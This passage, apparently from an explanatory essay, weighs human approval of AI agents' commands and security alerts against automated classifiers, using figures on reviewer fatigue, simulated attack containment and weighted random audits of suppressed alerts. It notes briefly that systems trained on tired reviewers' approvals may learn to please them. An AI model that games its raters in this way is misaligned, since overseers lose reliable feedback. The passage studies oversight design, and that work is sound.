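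Support for the individual remedies is uneven. Schroeder's annotators followed suggestions they saw before answering, so recording an independent answer first is a sensible precaution. The paper cites Ancker and colleagues to support tracking acceptance rates as a sign of fatigue, but that study compared clinicians with different alert loads and did not measure their fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. They also note that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

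The paper doesn't estimate how long these measures would take. A ten-second question on each of the 13,800 daily alerts at Yang's centre would take 38 hours a day, the working time of almost five more analysts. A minute on each of the riskiest 1% would take about two hours and 20 minutes a day. Extra questions are therefore practical only after something else has shortened the queue.

### Replacing routine approval with a classifier

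The strongest case against routine human approval is that a classifier may already do the job better. In Anthropic's comparison, a classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while testers refused 14%. Support for reviewers would have to make them more than six times as likely to catch a dangerous command to match the classifier, and no study cited here shows an improvement that large.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the objection that better AI will make human oversight unnecessary relies on advances nobody has demonstrated. Their reply doesn't fully answer the case for a classifier, which only has to outperform a hurried person on one kind of decision. They also argue that systems trained on ratings from worn-out people may learn to please those people, so developers should check approvals against an independent measure. That applies to a classifier too, if its training data include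 approvals given by reflex.

In Canale's simulations, fewer attacks were contained when people reviewed fewer alerts. When the system acted automatically on the language model's answers, people reviewed six alerts a day and the system contained 17 attacks, typically in about nine minutes. When a person reviewed every alert, there were 76 reviews a day and the centre contained 32 attacks, typically in 29 minutes. The simulation did not measure how accurate a real analyst would be after reviewing that many alerts in a day.

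The two positions overlap, since Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve human attention for decisions that need it. A classifier makes most sense for frequent, reversible decisions, such as pausing a file transfer, while people's time is better spent on rare decisions with severe consequences, such as shutting down a hospital's network. Using a classifier to replace approvals that people gave without reading loses little useful training data. But engineers still need some careful human labels to know when the classifier is wrong.

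### Auditing suppressed alerts at random

The labels that people give to difficult cases can't replace the missing labels for cases a model handles alone, because the two groups of cases differ, as *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) notes of fraud detection. Engineers also need people to label a random sample of the alerts that nobody would otherwise see.

Suppose a detector suppresses 100,000 alerts in a month. The centre picks 1% of them at random, and reviewers find three true alerts among those 1,000. That rate of 0.3% implies that the detector suppressed about 300 true alerts in total. Because the estimate rests on only three cases, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 60 to 880. Finding none would not prove that the detector was safe either, because an audit of this size would miss all 300 true alerts about 5% of the time.

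At 12 alerts an hour, the audit takes about 83 hours. Even a reviewer with a specificity of 99% would wrongly call about ten of the 997 harmless alerts true, so the audit would report 13 true alerts and imply that the detector had missed 1,300. A second person should therefore check every alert that the first calls true, which adds little work because there are so few. Reviewers may also miss true alerts, so the centre should measure their sensitivity with planted cases. If they catch only 60% of those cases, finding three true alerts suggests that the sample contained five.

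Engineers then add all 1,000 audited alerts to the training data with a weight of 100, so that each counts as much as 100 ordinary alerts. Every suppressed alert had a one-in-100 chance of selection, so each audited alert represents itself and 99 others. The general rule is

weight = 1 / probability of selection

Each alert that the detector showed to reviewers had a 100% chance of getting a label, so its weight is 1. Suppose the detector showed them 10,000 alerts, 250 of them true, and reviewers labelled them all correctly.

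| | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts in the training data | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| True alerts | 253 | 550 |
| Share of all alerts that are true | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Share of true alerts that the detector had suppressed | 1% | 55% |

Without weights, the suppressed attacks would be about 1% of the attacks in the training data, and the next model could ignore them with almost no increase in its training error. Their true share, estimated with the weights, is probably more than half. The harmless audited alerts need the same weight, because if only the three real attacks counted 100 times, 23% of suppressed alerts would appear to be attacks, and the next detector would send reviewers far too many alerts.

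Large weights also magnify mistakes, because one wrong label in the audit counts as 100 wrong labels. A centre can reduce this risk by sampling more heavily where it expects to find true alerts. It might audit 5% of the alerts just below the threshold, with a weight of 20, and 0.5% of the rest, with a weight of 200. If most missed attacks score just below the threshold, the audit will find more of them for about the same amount of work.

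An audit can bring back a type of alert that reviewers' errors removed. In the earlier login example, the detector suppressed 1,000 alerts a month, 50 of which reported real password thefts. A 1% audit would check ten a month and find about three thefts in six months. That estimated rate of 3 in 60, or 5%, is above the 3% cut-off, so the retrained detector would show login alerts again. A 10% audit would check as many alerts in about 18 days. But if the auditors caught only 40% of the thefts, as the tired reviewers did, the estimate would settle at around 2% and the alerts would stay suppressed.
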